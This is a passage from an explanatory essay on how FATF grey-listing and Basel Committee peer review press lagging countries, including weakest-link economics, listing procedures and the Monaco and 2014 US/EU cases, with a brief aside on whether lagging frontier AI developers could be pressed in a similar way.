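# Grey lists, peer review and market access: how banking regimes press their weakest members, and whether lagging AI developers could be pressed the same way

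## Why one weak member can endanger the rest, and what the two banking bodies are

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision write international standards for finance. FATF's standards cover the financing of terrorism and money laundering, which is making the proceeds of crime look like lawful income. The Basel Committee's standards cover bank safety, especially how large a loss a bank must be able to absorb. Neither body can pass a law or fine a country, but both try to raise the standards of laggards, countries whose standards are well below those their peers have agreed or adopted.

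Banking regimes press their weakest members because money and bank losses cross borders. Economists call it a weakest-link problem when everyone's protection depends on whoever protects least. If finance works that way, strict countries cannot make themselves safe by becoming stricter, and only pressing the laggard helps. If it works that way only partly, the case for pressure is weaker and depends on who the laggard is.

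### Total effort, best effort and lowest effort

Economists used to assume that the amount of a shared good is the sum of what each member contributes. Jack Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) added two other rules. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when several laboratories look for the same vaccine and one success serves everybody. Under the weakest-link rule, only the smallest counts, as with a chain, where each person responsible for a link can limit the strength of the whole. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates all three rules with city defences. Under the sum rule, the city has one wall whose strength is the sum of the builders' work. Under best-shot, it has several walls and only the highest matters. Under weakest-link, it has one uneven wall that is as good as its lowest point.

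Suppose three countries, A, B and C, make efforts of 8, 6 and 1 on a common scale. A country's effort is x, and the protection all three enjoy is X.

| Rule | Formula | Protection now | A goes from 8 to 10 | C goes from 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | X = x(A) + x(B) + x(C) | 15 | 17 | 17 |
| Best effort | X = max(x(A), x(B), x(C)) | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Lowest effort | X = min(x(A), x(B), x(C)) | 1 | 1 | 3 |

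Under the first formula, two more units of effort from the strictest country count as much as two from the laggard, but under the last formula they add nothing.

A country can leave the work to a neighbour when efforts add up, but not when the lowest effort counts, because its own slackness then lowers its protection along with everyone else's. Hirshleifer concluded that the shortfall in a shared good should be much milder under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, and worst under best-shot. Laboratory experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed this ordering.

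Varian shows that when every member has the same costs and benefits, the level of effort each would choose alone is also the best level for the group, however many members there are. Problems arise when members differ. Suppose A, B and C value protection equally, but a unit of effort costs A and B 1 each and C 4. One more unit from everybody costs 6 in total, so the group should increase effort until the gain to each country from another unit has fallen to 2, the average cost. C stops when its own gain has fallen to 4. Between those two points, A and B would gain more from extra protection than their own effort costs them, but they cannot get it without C. Each new member makes the problem worse, or at best no better, since the newcomer may find effort costlier than any existing member does.

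Even without such differences, a group can get stuck at a very low level of effort. No member gains by doing more than the member who does least, so any common level up to a certain ceiling is stable once everyone expects it.

Varian's remedy is a negligence rule, taken from accident law, which sets a standard of due care and makes only the members who fall below it pay for the losses of others. Making members pay whenever the system fails does not work in general here, because a member sure of full compensation has no reason to make an effort, and a weakest-link system needs effort from everyone. The standard also gives members one level of care to expect of each other. FATF and the Basel Committee also start with a published minimum, but they have no court to make members who fall below it pay.

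### Dirty money

Money laundering comes close to the lowest-effort case because of the way banks pay one another. Suppose banks in A and B ask where large deposits come from, but banks in C do not. A drug trafficker with $2 million in cash deposits it in C in the name of a company that exists only on paper. That company then pays an invoice from a second company in A, which the trafficker also owns, for goods nobody shipped. To the bank in A, the transfer looks like an ordinary business payment.

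The payment travels through correspondent banking, in which one bank holds accounts and makes payments for another, giving it access to foreign currencies and payment systems. A small bank in C usually cannot settle a dollar payment by itself, so it keeps an account at a large New York bank, which pays on its behalf. The New York bank has never met the man with the cash and relies on the bank in C to have questioned him. Small economies depend heavily on these accounts. The IMF (2018) described their withdrawal from the Caribbean as a critical concern, and brought international and local banks together to try to restore them.

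FATF has built its case on this picture. Global safeguards, in the words of FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions*, "are only as strong as the jurisdiction with the weakest measures". Criminals go "shopping" for weak regimes, according to O'Donoghue (2024), in *FATF wants aligned national AML standards*, a news report on the organisation's call for consistent rules. (AML stands for anti-money laundering.)

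This model is too simple in several respects. It assumes that protection equals the lowest effort, so A and B would gain nothing by doing more than C and would cut back to C's level. Strict countries don't cut back, and they have good reason not to. Their banks still catch criminals who never take their money abroad, and their police can still seize the house bought with the money from C.

The minimum formula also leaves out the size of a country's financial sector. A country with a handful of tiny banks cannot absorb billions without someone noticing. FATF allows for this by giving priority to laggards with larger financial sectors, for example those with assets of $5 billion or more. The largest flow of dirty money is also not necessarily where the rules are weakest. A report covered by VOA, the American broadcaster, in 2004 described the United States as the world's principal money-laundering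 jurisdiction. The legal scholars Goldbarsht and de Koker (2024), in *Global Standard-Setting on Financial Crime*, treat the weakest-link idea as a theory open to criticism and ask for more research.

The most serious mismatch between Hirshleifer's model and banking is motive. In the model, the laggard shares in the damage it does, so free riding stays modest. But a country that takes in dirty money may collect deposits, fees and jobs while most of the crime happens elsewhere. Its banks also have few profit reasons of their own to scrutinise transactions, as Zerden (2022) notes in *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*, in a review of the political scientist Julia Morse's work. An appeal to the common interest is unlikely to change such a country's mind, so some form of pressure has to make it lose more from lax controls than it gains.

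### Bank capital

Bank capital is the funding that comes from a bank's shareholders and that the bank does not have to repay. Suppose a bank has lent out $100 million, of which $92 million came from depositors and other lenders and $8 million from shareholders. If borrowers default on $5 million, the shareholders lose most of their stake and the depositors lose nothing. If borrowers default on $10 million, the bank has only $90 million in loans left to cover the $92 million it owes.

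A capital ratio is a bank's capital divided by its assets, with each asset weighted for risk. In 1988, the Basel Committee's first accord set the minimum ratio at 8 percent. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, describes this as the first global minimum for international banks. The accord counted a loan to a company in full and a typical home mortgage at half its value. A bank with $60 million of company loans and $40 million of mortgages therefore had risk-weighted assets of $80 million and needed at least $6.4 million of capital.

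When banks in one country hold little capital, they endanger other countries in two ways. First, banks lend to each other across borders, so when a bank fails, banks abroad can be left with loans that nobody will repay. Second, banks compete. Suppose shareholders expect a return of 12 percent a year and depositors accept 4. Funding $100 million of loans then costs $4.64 million a year if 8 percent of the money is capital, and $4.32 million if 4 percent is. If those rates stay the same, a bank under the laxer rule can undercut its rivals by about a third of a percentage point, and the rivals will ask their own government for the same rule. Supervisors have this problem in mind when they speak of a level playing field.

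Still, this is some way from a pure weakest-link problem. Well-capitalised banks in A really are safer than thinly capitalised ones, whatever happens in C, because their own cushion absorbs part of the loss that C sends them. An intermediate formula fits better, and Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, supplied one. Rank the efforts from smallest to largest and give each a weight:

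X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

This is the plain sum when every weight is 1, and the weakest link when the first weight is 1 and the others are 0. Between these cases, countries that make more effort get smaller weights. If the three countries above, with efforts of 1, 6 and 8, have weights of 1, ½ and ¼, protection is 1 + 3 + 2 = 6. Two more units of effort from the laggard raise it to 8, while two more from the strictest country raise it only to 6.5. Pressing the laggard still adds the most protection, but extra effort by the others now adds some too.

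Even this version leaves out size, which matters a great deal in banking. The failure of a giant bank under fairly strict rules can do far more harm than the failure of a small one under lax rules. The 2008 financial crisis began in the United States, a founding member of the Basel Committee.

### The two bodies

The leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, created FATF at their Paris summit in July 1989 out of concern about drug money. FATF's *30 Years* (2019) recounts that the United Nations had put the proceeds of drug trafficking at $300 billion for 1987, that many countries had no law allowing authorities to pursue laundered money, and that profits vanished into the financial system as soon as they crossed a border. The task force began with 16 members: the seven summit countries, the European Commission and eight others, including Switzerland and Luxembourg. Within a year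 it agreed 40 Recommendations, which remain the core of its standards, and in 1991 it began to check whether members followed them. It added terrorist financing to its remit after the attacks of September 2001, and the financing of weapons of mass destruction in 2012.

FATF now lists 38 member countries and territories, including Russia, whose membership it suspended in February 2023. The European Commission and the Gulf Co-operation Council are also members, as organisations. Members decide by consensus. Nine regional bodies, such as the Caribbean Financial Action Task Force, apply the same standards to their own members, bringing the total to more than 200 jurisdictions. Zerden describes this as a way of reaching non-members without changing who governs FATF. Most jurisdictions subject to the standards therefore have no seat of their own in the body that sets them.

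FATF has little legal authority. Its *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019) creates, by its own terms, no legal rights or obligations. Members commit to carrying out the Recommendations and undergoing mutual evaluation, FATF's peer review of a country's laws and how well they work. A bank in Manila or Madrid has to check its customers because Philippine or Spanish law requires it. FATF exerts its influence by getting countries to pass and apply such laws, partly by publishing lists of those that fall short. The United Nations Security Council has made one FATF principle, that countries must treat all terrorist financing as a crime, binding in international law.

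The Basel Committee is older and began with a bank failure. In June 1974 German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt during the business day, after other banks had paid it German marks but before it had paid them the dollars it owed in return. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich industrial countries, set up the committee at the end of that year, and it first met in February 1975. It sits at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, Switzerland. Its members are 45 central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, which together oversee more than 90 percent of the world's banking assets, according to *Basel Committee at 50* (Das and Byres, 2024). The committee has no counterpart to FATF's network of regional bodies, but many countries outside it adopt its standards.

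The Basel Committee's charter, like FATF's mandate, gives it little formal power. The committee has no supranational authority, and its decisions have no legal force. National regulators have to write each standard into their own rules, and they do so slowly. The final part of Basel III, the set of reforms that followed the 2008 crisis, was due to take effect from January 2023. By the end of September 2026, by the committee's count, three quarters of member jurisdictions had published rules for all of that part, and it was fully in force in 47 percent of them. Since 2012 the committee has also had members review one another's rules and has published the results.

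### Frontier AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several have a safety framework, a published statement of which dangerous capabilities the company tests for, such as help with making a biological weapon, and what it will do if it finds them. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argue in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that misuse and accidents can spread across borders much as dirty money does, that states may be tempted to undercut one another's rules, and that FATF is one possible model for an international response. It is unclear whether similar pressure could reach a laggard in AI, which may be a company instead of a country and may be far richer than most of the places FATF has pressed.

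## How a country gets onto the FATF grey list and off it

FATF keeps two public lists of countries that fall short of its standards. The grey list, officially "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", contains countries that have agreed to fix serious deficiencies by set dates. The black list contains high-risk countries, and FATF asks other countries to apply extra checks or countermeasures against them. Members revise both lists at plenary meetings, normally held in February, June and October. After the plenary that ended on 30 October 2026, the grey list had 18 countries and the black list had three.

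FATF usually puts a country on the grey list only after a long evaluation, a one-year grace period and a negotiation over what the country has to fix. FATF adopted this slow procedure after trying a blunter one.

### The list of 2000 to 2006

In February 2000 FATF published 25 criteria for identifying countries that obstructed the fight against money laundering, for example through strict bank secrecy or a refusal to answer foreign investigators. It then reviewed 47 non-member countries and territories and named 23 of them "non-cooperative countries and territories", 15 in June 2000 and eight in 2001. The first batch included Nauru and the Cayman Islands, but also Israel and Russia. FATF called for countermeasures against Nauru, Ukraine and Myanmar. Many of the others passed new laws quickly, and four were off the list within a year. Myanmar was the last to come off, in October 2006.

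The countries on the list resented it. FATF's members had written the criteria, acted as judges and left themselves out of the review. The IMF, whose own assessments of countries are voluntary, was also uneasy about the method. In 2002 the IMF and the World Bank agreed to start assessing money-laundering controls themselves, provided that FATF held no new round of naming countries during a trial year, and FATF never held another round.

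In 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, asked FATF for a new public list of high-risk countries, and the first version appeared in February 2010. Unlike the old list, it separated countries that had agreed to reform from those that had not, which gave governments a reason to agree. FATF also now judged its members by the same process as everyone else. The first group under monitoring included two members, Greece and Turkey. Another member, South Africa, left the grey list only in October 2025, along with three other African countries (FATF, 2025).

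### Two sets of grades

The path to the grey list normally starts with a mutual evaluation, in which assessors from other governments grade the country in two ways. They rate it compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant on each of the 40 Recommendations, depending on whether it has the necessary laws and institutions. They then judge how well the system works against 11 "immediate outcomes", such as whether prosecutors pursue money launderers and courts confiscate the profits, and rate each one high, substantial, moderate or low. A country can be rated compliant for its money-laundering law and still be rated low on results because it has never imprisoned anyone for the crime.

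The assessors visit the country, draft a report and argue over it with the government. FATF's plenary then debates the report for three to four hours on average, concentrating on about five disputed points, and adopts it as FATF's own. Regional bodies run the same kind of review for their members.

FATF (2024) sets out what happens next in its *Procedures for the FATF AML/CFT/CPF Mutual Evaluations, Follow-Up and ICRG*, in a version of October 2024 that it amended again in June 2026. The last four letters of the title stand for the International Co-operation Review Group, the FATF committee that handles listing. Under the October 2024 text, the plenary refers a country to this group if its report contains any one of these results:

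- 15 or more of the 40 Recommendations rated partially compliant or non-compliant.
- Three or more of six core Recommendations rated partially compliant or non-compliant. The six cover the crime of money laundering, the crime of terrorist financing, the freezing of terrorists' assets, customer checks, record-keeping and the reporting of suspicious transactions.
- Nine or more of the 11 outcomes rated moderate or low, with at least two of them low.
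- Six or more of the 11 outcomes rated low.

A country with good marks on 37 Recommendations is still referred if its three poor marks are for customer checks, record-keeping and suspicious-transaction reports. A country with sound laws avoids referral if it is rated moderate on all 11 outcomes, because none is low, or if it has five low ratings and six substantial ones. In either case it goes into "enhanced follow-up", in which experts check its progress about three years later.

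A country can also be referred to the review group without a poor evaluation. Any delegation can nominate another country if it has direct and specific knowledge of a serious problem there, such as a persistent failure to help foreign investigators. FATF also reviews countries that stay outside the network entirely or do not let their evaluation be published in good time.

These thresholds apply to the fifth round of evaluations, which began in 2024. FATF (2022) designed the round as a six-year cycle. Countries had previously waited about ten years on average between evaluations, according to FATF's outline of the new methodology. FATF sets the order by the age of a country's last report, its risks and the size of its economy and financial sector. Each country now receives a roadmap of "key recommended actions" with its report and has three years to carry them out. A FATF member that fails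 to do so can expect a mission to its ministers, then a formal public statement and possibly the suspension of its membership. The June 2026 plenary adopted reports on Canada and Türkiye under these rules (FATF, 2026, *Outcomes FATF Plenary, 17-19 June 2026*).

### Which failing countries FATF takes on

Failing grades do not always lead to close review. In October 2024 FATF (2024) announced that it would give priority to three groups among the countries that meet the referral criteria:

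- FATF members.
- Countries that the World Bank classes as high-income, except those with two banks or fewer.
- Countries with financial sectors above $10 billion. FATF measures this by broad money, which is roughly the cash and bank deposits in a country. The earlier threshold was $5 billion.

The remaining countries go into a pool, where each country's regional body follows its progress. The review group can take up any of their cases at any time if members raise concerns. FATF thus concentrates on lagging countries that are large or rich enough to do damage abroad.

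The new criteria also give relief to the least developed countries, a United Nations category of the poorest and most vulnerable states, but the two texts differ on how much. Under the announcement, such a country stays out of close review unless FATF agrees that it poses a significant risk. Under the *Procedures*, a least developed country above the $10 billion line goes into the review pool unless the review group reaches consensus that it does not pose such a risk. Because FATF decides by consensus, a few dissenting members could keep a country out of review under the first wording and keep it in under the second.

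FATF expects the changes to halve the number of low-capacity countries listed in the coming cycle. This forecast can't be checked yet, because the new criteria apply to the fifth round, and the four countries that FATF added to the grey list in 2026 were all evaluated under the older rules, in reports from 2024.

### A year's grace and a promise

FATF first gives a country under review an observation period, generally 12 months, or two years for a least developed country, to work through its roadmap. A regional panel of government experts, called a joint group, then examines the results. If the panel is satisfied that the country has fully or largely carried out every action, it proposes ending the process, and the country never appears on the grey list.

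If anything substantial remains, the panel works with the country to draw up an action plan with a deadline for each item. FATF calls this plan a "revised roadmap" in its current procedures but still uses "action plan" in its public statements. FATF then asks the government for a "high-level political commitment" to carry out the plan. Once the government has made that commitment and the plenary has adopted the plan, FATF puts the country on the grey list.

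The test at the end of the observation period is strict. FATF listed Kuwait in February 2026 with three items to finish, even though the country had made significant progress on "the vast majority" of its recommended actions (FATF 2026, statement of 19 June). One item was to bring more investigations and prosecutions over money moving across its borders. Papua New Guinea joined the list at the same plenary with seven items, and Bosnia and Herzegovina joined in June with nine. The four countries added in 2026 were listed 17 to 20 months after their evaluation reports were adopted.

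Many of the items require a country to show results. Bolivia has to increase its prosecutions for money laundering, and Nepal has to find and punish large illegal money-transfer businesses without cutting poor people off from finance. Producing a run of convictions takes longer than passing a missing law, which a parliament can do in a week, because the government needs investigators and evidence.

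### Getting off

A country on the grey list reports its progress to the joint group. Countries used to report for each of the three plenaries a year. The October 2024 procedures allow a country with no early deadlines to report for every second plenary, but FATF puts it back on the three-a-year schedule if it misses the deadlines for most of its items. The group rates each item as fully, largely, partly or not addressed. It counts only laws and measures already in force when the country submits its information, so it does not count a bill still before parliament.

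When the review group finds that the country has finished its plan, it sends a team of at least five people, normally for two days. The team meets a minister, officials and private firms to check that the reforms are in place and that the government intends to keep them. It reports to the review group's next meeting, and the plenary then decides whether to take the country off the list.

The joint group has more influence over this decision than its position at the bottom of the hierarchy suggests. If it agrees on a proposal, the plenary can change that proposal only by consensus, so a country that persuades the whole group is very likely to get off the list. If the joint group cannot agree, the dispute goes to the review group and then to the plenary, and if they cannot agree either, the country's status stays the same. Governments that want to keep a country on the list therefore have to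 prevent agreement in the joint group and then keep objecting in the review group and the plenary.

### The black list

A country moves toward the black list if its government refuses to commit to an action plan, or commits and then makes too little progress. From about a year after the commitment, the review group can declare progress insufficient because most items are overdue or the government has stopped cooperating. Under its procedures, FATF then issues a public statement asking its members to have their banks apply enhanced due diligence, which means closer checks in proportion to the risk, for example on where a customer's money comes from. If the country still does not act, FATF may call for countermeasures, which restrict business with the country.

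Myanmar is under the milder call, and North Korea and Iran are under the harsher one. *FATF Plenary and Working Group Meetings 2026* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, describes the measures. FATF asks countries to end correspondent banking with North Korean banks, close those banks' branches and subsidiaries on their territory, and limit business with North Korean persons. For Iran, it urges measures such as restricting new branches and offices of financial institutions. Iran has not completed most of its 2016 action plan. It has reported on its ratification of the UN treaties on organised crime and terrorist financing, but FATF considers its reservations to them too broad. FATF has offered to consider suspending the countermeasures if Iran ratifies and applies the treaties in line with FATF standards.

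FATF is slow to move a country from grey to black. Cameroon, Haiti, South Sudan and Vietnam were all still on the grey list in June 2026, though all their deadlines had expired. FATF first hardens its language. In June it "strongly" urged Vietnam, whose last deadlines passed in May 2025, to carry out its plan swiftly. In October it expressed significant concern and said it would consider next steps unless Vietnam made tangible improvements by the following plenary. Any statement calling for extra checks needs consensus in the plenary, so a country that misses a deadline risks the black list but isn't automatically moved there.

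### What other countries do about a grey-listing

FATF does not ask other countries to impose restrictions on a grey-listed one. In its June 2026 statement, it "does not call for the application of enhanced due diligence measures" to the countries named. It only encourages governments to consider its findings when they judge risk, and it warns them against de-risking, or ending business with a whole class of customers or countries instead of assessing each one. It also asks them not to disrupt humanitarian aid or the money that migrants send home.

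National authorities turn this mild request into rules of very different strength. In the United States, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network told banks about the October 2026 changes and said they should consider FATF's position when reviewing their risk policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). In its *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement on list of Jurisdictions* (2026), the Securities Commission of The Bahamas similarly encourages firms to include the listed countries' risks in their own assessments, and reminds them that FATF has not called for enhanced checks. Malta's financial intelligence unit (FIAU) is stricter, and its *FATF Public Statements* (2026) refers firms to measures that they must take under a binding regulation.

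The European Union has the most far-reaching rule. The European Commission keeps its own list of "high-risk third countries", which largely follows FATF's, and banks throughout the EU must apply enhanced checks to business involving any country on it. If a company in a listed country sends €300,000 to Milan to buy a flat, the Italian bank must do more than identify the company and its owner, as it normally would. It must also ask where the money and the owner's wealth came from and why the company is buying the flat, get a senior manager's approval for the relationship, and watch the account more closely afterwards. Each step takes staff time, and a bank with few customers from that country may decide that serving them isn't worth the effort.

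As a result, enhanced checks on a grey-listed country can become compulsory across the EU even though FATF did not ask for any. However, the two lists match only loosely. The EU list covers only "third countries", meaning those outside the EU, so Bulgaria, an EU member, spent three years on FATF's grey list without this consequence. The Commission also acts later than FATF. *Major milestone for Monaco* (Povey, 2026) reports that on 7 December 2026 the Commission announced it would add Iraq, Kuwait and Papua New Guinea. FATF had listed two of them ten months earlier. The Commission did not add Bosnia and Herzegovina, which FATF had listed on the same day as Iraq.

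These are the legal effects. Banks and investors may pull back further than any rule obliges them to.

### Monaco, from June 2024 to October 2026

Monaco, a small, very rich state whose economy depends on banking, property and foreign investors, is an example of how these steps fit together. It belongs to MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe's regional evaluation body, which adopted a critical report on it in December 2022. Monaco passed new laws during its observation period but did not finish the work, and in June 2024 it committed to an action plan and was placed on the grey list. It would still have been a priority under the criteria FATF adopted four months later, because it is a high-income country with more than two banks.

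The plan had six parts. Monaco had to:

- understand better the risks from money laundering and from income tax fraud committed abroad;
- ask other countries more often to trace and seize criminal assets;
- punish firms that broke the rules, including those on declaring who really owns a company;
- give its financial intelligence unit, the office that receives banks' reports of suspicious transactions, enough staff and better reports;
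- speed up its courts, with more investigating judges and prosecutors, and impose penalties for money laundering that deter;
- seize more property suspected of coming from crime.

Most of this meant acting against customers and firms that brought business to a state that depends partly on other people's wealth. Little of it required new laws.

Monaco deferred reporting at its first opportunity, in October 2024, according to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2024). FATF allows this for countries without immediate deadlines. By February 2026 Monaco had made progress, but FATF still pressed it to resolve the open points, including those on penalties. The government was recruiting two more prosecutors and strengthening the financial section of the prosecutor's office, according to Monaco Life's *Financial watchdog recognises Monaco improvements but calls for sanctions boost*.

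On 19 June 2026, the plenary made an "initial determination" that Monaco had substantially completed its plan. This finding was preliminary, as Tanti (2026) explained in *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*, and the country stayed on the list until assessors had seen the reforms for themselves. Their visit had not yet taken place in September, according to Brodie (2026) in *Monaco reports major progress in anti-money laundering fight, FATF plans on-site visit*. On 30 October, the plenary in Paris removed Monaco from the list, 28 months after adding it.

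FATF credited Monaco with stronger cooperation in tracing criminal assets, tougher penalties, more resources for investigators and courts, and greater efforts to seize assets (Brodie, 2026, *Monaco finally exits FATF Grey List in major victory for Principality*). Outsiders will find it hard to judge how large these improvements were, because FATF's June statement on Monaco names each reform but gives no number of seizures, fines or convictions, before or after.

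The EU's extra checks on Monaco outlasted its FATF grey-listing. The European Commission moved to add Monaco to the EU's own list in June 2025, a year after FATF listed it, and announced the removal only on 7 December 2026. The European Parliament and the member governments must still scrutinise that decision, which takes effect 20 days after its official publication. Until then, Povey notes, banks in the EU have to keep applying the enhanced checks to Monaco. Monaco also has to keep working with MONEYVAL to maintain its reforms.

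### How long countries stay

Six countries left the grey list in 2026. Algeria had spent 20 months on it, Côte d'Ivoire 24, Monaco and Namibia 28 each, Bulgaria 36 and the Democratic Republic of the Congo 48. The median is 28 months, so Monaco's stay was typical. But countries that have left are a favourable sample, since those that are stuck do not appear in it. The 18 that remained after 30 October 2026 made their commitments on these dates:

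| Commitment to FATF | Still on the grey list after 30 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| February 2010 | Syria, Yemen |
| June 2021 | Haiti, South Sudan |
| June 2023 | Cameroon, Vietnam |
| February 2024 | Kenya |
| June 2024 | Venezuela |
| October 2024 | Angola, Lebanon |
| February 2025 | Laos, Nepal |
| June 2025 | Bolivia, British Virgin Islands |
| February 2026 | Kuwait, Papua New Guinea |
| June 2026 | Bosnia and Herzegovina, Iraq |

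Ten of the 18 had made their commitment at least two years earlier, and six of those ten more than three years earlier. A government that is put on the list can reasonably plan for two to three years on it, and longer if the state is weak or at war.

Most countries eventually get off the list. By October 2024, FATF had reviewed 137 countries and territories and publicly named 112 of them, according to *"Black and grey" lists*, a page by SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence unit. Of those 112, 85 (about three quarters) had made the required reforms and left the process. These figures count reforms that FATF accepted and don't measure whether money laundering fell.

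Syria and Yemen have been on the list longest because FATF has not been able to make the visit that ends the procedure. It found in June 2014 that both had completed their action plans, but the security situation has prevented it from sending a team to either country, and both were still on the list more than 12 years later. The Democratic Republic of the Congo risked a similar delay in June 2026, when FATF warned that a public health situation there might make the visit unsafe, but the country came off the list that October.

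## How the Basel Committee deals with members that fall short

The Basel Committee compares each member's banking rules with the standards all members have agreed, then grades them and publishes the grade. It has no power to do more, and no equivalent of the grey list. Governments can go further by keeping out foreign banks whose home supervision they distrust, but a poor grade does not trigger this. The large economies that wrote Basel III have been late to apply its final part, and some have cited another's delay as the reason.

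### A year of peer review

The committee did not peer-review its members until 2012. Das and Byres recall that it had let each member apply the standards at its own discretion and left outside assessment to the IMF and the World Bank. It set up the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) after the 2008 crisis, when many people doubted that banks' capital ratios meant much.

The programme has three strands, according to *RCAP*, the Basel Committee's summary of the programme's remit. Members report their progress in adopting each standard (timeliness). Officials from other members check whether the adopted rules match the standard (consistency). The committee also examines whether banks in different countries calculate their ratios the same way (outcomes). Only the consistency reviews lead to a grade for the content of a country's rules.

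The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) sets out a procedure that takes about 12 months. The country first assesses its own rules against the Basel text. The committee's secretariat then assembles a team of officials from outside the country, typically a leader and six others when the review covers the newest capital rules. Two team members cover each part. One flags everything that is not clearly compliant, and the other then removes any wording differences that have no practical effect.

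The team then estimates how much the remaining gaps matter, using a sample of banks that together normally hold at least 60 percent of the relevant assets. Suppose a bank reports $10 billion of capital against $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 10 percent. If those assets would be $105 billion under the Basel text, the ratio falls to about 9.5 percent, so the gap in the rules overstates the bank's ratio by about half a percentage point. The team uses its judgement for gaps that can't be measured this way, such as a missing rule on who checks a bank's risk models. It also considers whether a gap that is harmless today could become important within three years.

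The country hears about suspected gaps four to six months before publication and sees its provisional grades about three months before. It can still amend its rules until a cut-off date shortly afterwards, and the team then grades the amended version, ignoring any rule that is still a draft on that date. If a country needs more time for a change that would materially improve its rules, the team leader can recommend a delay, normally of no more than three months. Like FATF's observation period, this gives a government a reason to act before the final grades. In 2014 the committee said that many members it had assessed had already amended their rules in response to the findings.

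A separate review team of three or four people checks that the grades are in proportion to the gaps. The country or either team can escalate a dispute to a Peer Review Board, which includes the committee's chair and secretary general. The full committee then approves the report by consensus. The country under review may comment at that meeting but takes no part in the decision. If members still disagree, the report records the minority view in a footnote, so an ally's objection need not block publication, whereas it might in FATF. The report also includes the country's reply.

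### Four grades and no penalty

Assessors grade each component of the standard and then the country's rules as a whole:

| Grade | Combined effect of the gaps on financial stability or fair competition |
|---|---|
| Compliant | None |
| Largely compliant | Limited |
| Partially non-compliant | Significant |
| Non-compliant | Severe, or the country has not adopted the standard |

Until 2025 the third grade was called "materially non-compliant". The committee changed the name for clarity, and it now states in its press releases that this grade is one notch above the lowest.

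The grading method leans towards severity. Gaps that nobody can measure can only lower a grade, and the overall grade should normally be no more than one notch better than the grade of the worst component. Rules stricter than Basel's are welcome but do not make up for a gap elsewhere.

The grades cover only the text of the rules. Assessors leave it to the IMF and the World Bank to check whether banks follow the rules and supervisors enforce them. A country can therefore earn the top grade by adopting the required rules, even if its banks and supervisors change nothing in practice.

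The handbook sets no penalty for a bad grade, such as a fine, a suspension or a restriction on the country's banks. Later assessors check the important gaps again, but until then a member has to report back only if it has changed its rules, so a member that changes nothing doesn't have to explain why. Members wrote follow-up reports on the first round of reviews, but the Basel Committee (2018) said it had not reviewed or evaluated them. A bad grade hurts a member only if its officials care what their peers think or if investors trust its banks less.

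### The United States and the European Union in 2014

The committee published its reports on the United States and the European Union on the same day, 5 December 2014. It had already found seven other members compliant, including China and Brazil. The two largest banking powers in the West did worse:

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Components compliant | 7 | 8 |
| Largely compliant | 4 | 4 |
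| Materially non-compliant | 2 | 1 |
| Non-compliant | 0 | 1 |
| Overall grade | Largely compliant | Materially non-compliant |

One of the two weak American components was securitisation, which means bundling loans and selling claims on the bundle. At the time, the Basel standard based the capital required for such a claim largely on its credit rating. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the crisis, forbids US bank regulators to rely on ratings, so they used a formula instead. They argued that it required more capital on average, but the Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2014) found that the US rules produced materially lower risk-weighted assets at some large banks. The other weak component was the standard method for market risk, the risk of losses on assets a bank trades. The United States had made a temporary Basel rule permanent. The regulators replied that they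 had kept it because the committee was about to rewrite that whole part of the standard.

The United States also benefited from amendments its agencies proposed on 18 November 2014, after the assessors had finished their main work. The amendments covered how banks use their own models to rate borrowers. The committee moved the cut-off date to the end of November, and the assessors counted the proposals although none was final. They wrote that they would otherwise have assessed that component less favourably. Under the 2025 handbook, a proposal would earn no credit.

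The EU's lowest grade was for its rules on derivatives. If a bank has a ten-year interest-rate contract with an airline, the contract can lose value when the airline looks more likely to default, even if it never does. Basel III requires banks to hold capital against such losses, a requirement known as the credit valuation adjustment (CVA) charge. EU law exempted certain contracts from this charge, including some with non-financial companies and public bodies.

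The EU's other weak component was credit risk at banks that use their own models. The Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* (2014) traced that grade mainly to the treatment of loans to governments, companies and small businesses. The EU deliberately set its discount for small-business loans to offset Basel III's increase in the capital that a bank needs in normal times, from 8 to 10.5 percent of risk-weighted assets. It multiplied the risk weights of these loans by 0.7619, which is 8 divided by 10.5. For a €1 million loan with a 100 percent risk weight, a bank still needed €80,000 of capital instead of €105,000.

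*The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III*, an analysis by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, attributes these exemptions to a political wish to steer credit towards struggling governments and companies. Basel standards apply only to internationally active banks, so the EU could have limited the exemptions to small and medium-sized banks without lowering its grade, but it chose one set of rules for all banks.

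Bruegel judged the reviews rigorous and their results authoritative, but its account suggests that a member can persuade assessors to raise its grade. In 2012 assessors marked the EU's draft definition of capital materially non-compliant, partly because it treated banks' insurance subsidiaries leniently. In 2014 they graded the final version largely compliant, although it kept the main departures from the Basel standard. EU negotiators had apparently convinced the assessors that the effect was smaller than they had thought.

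The European Commission answered the 2014 report calmly. In a statement carried by Mondo Visione, a financial news service, it said that legislators had introduced the small-business discount on purpose and that future reviews of the law might take the findings into account. Leaders of the main groups in the European Parliament were angrier. They said the Basel Committee worked "without legitimacy and without any transparency" and could not modify decisions taken democratically.

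### What each side changed

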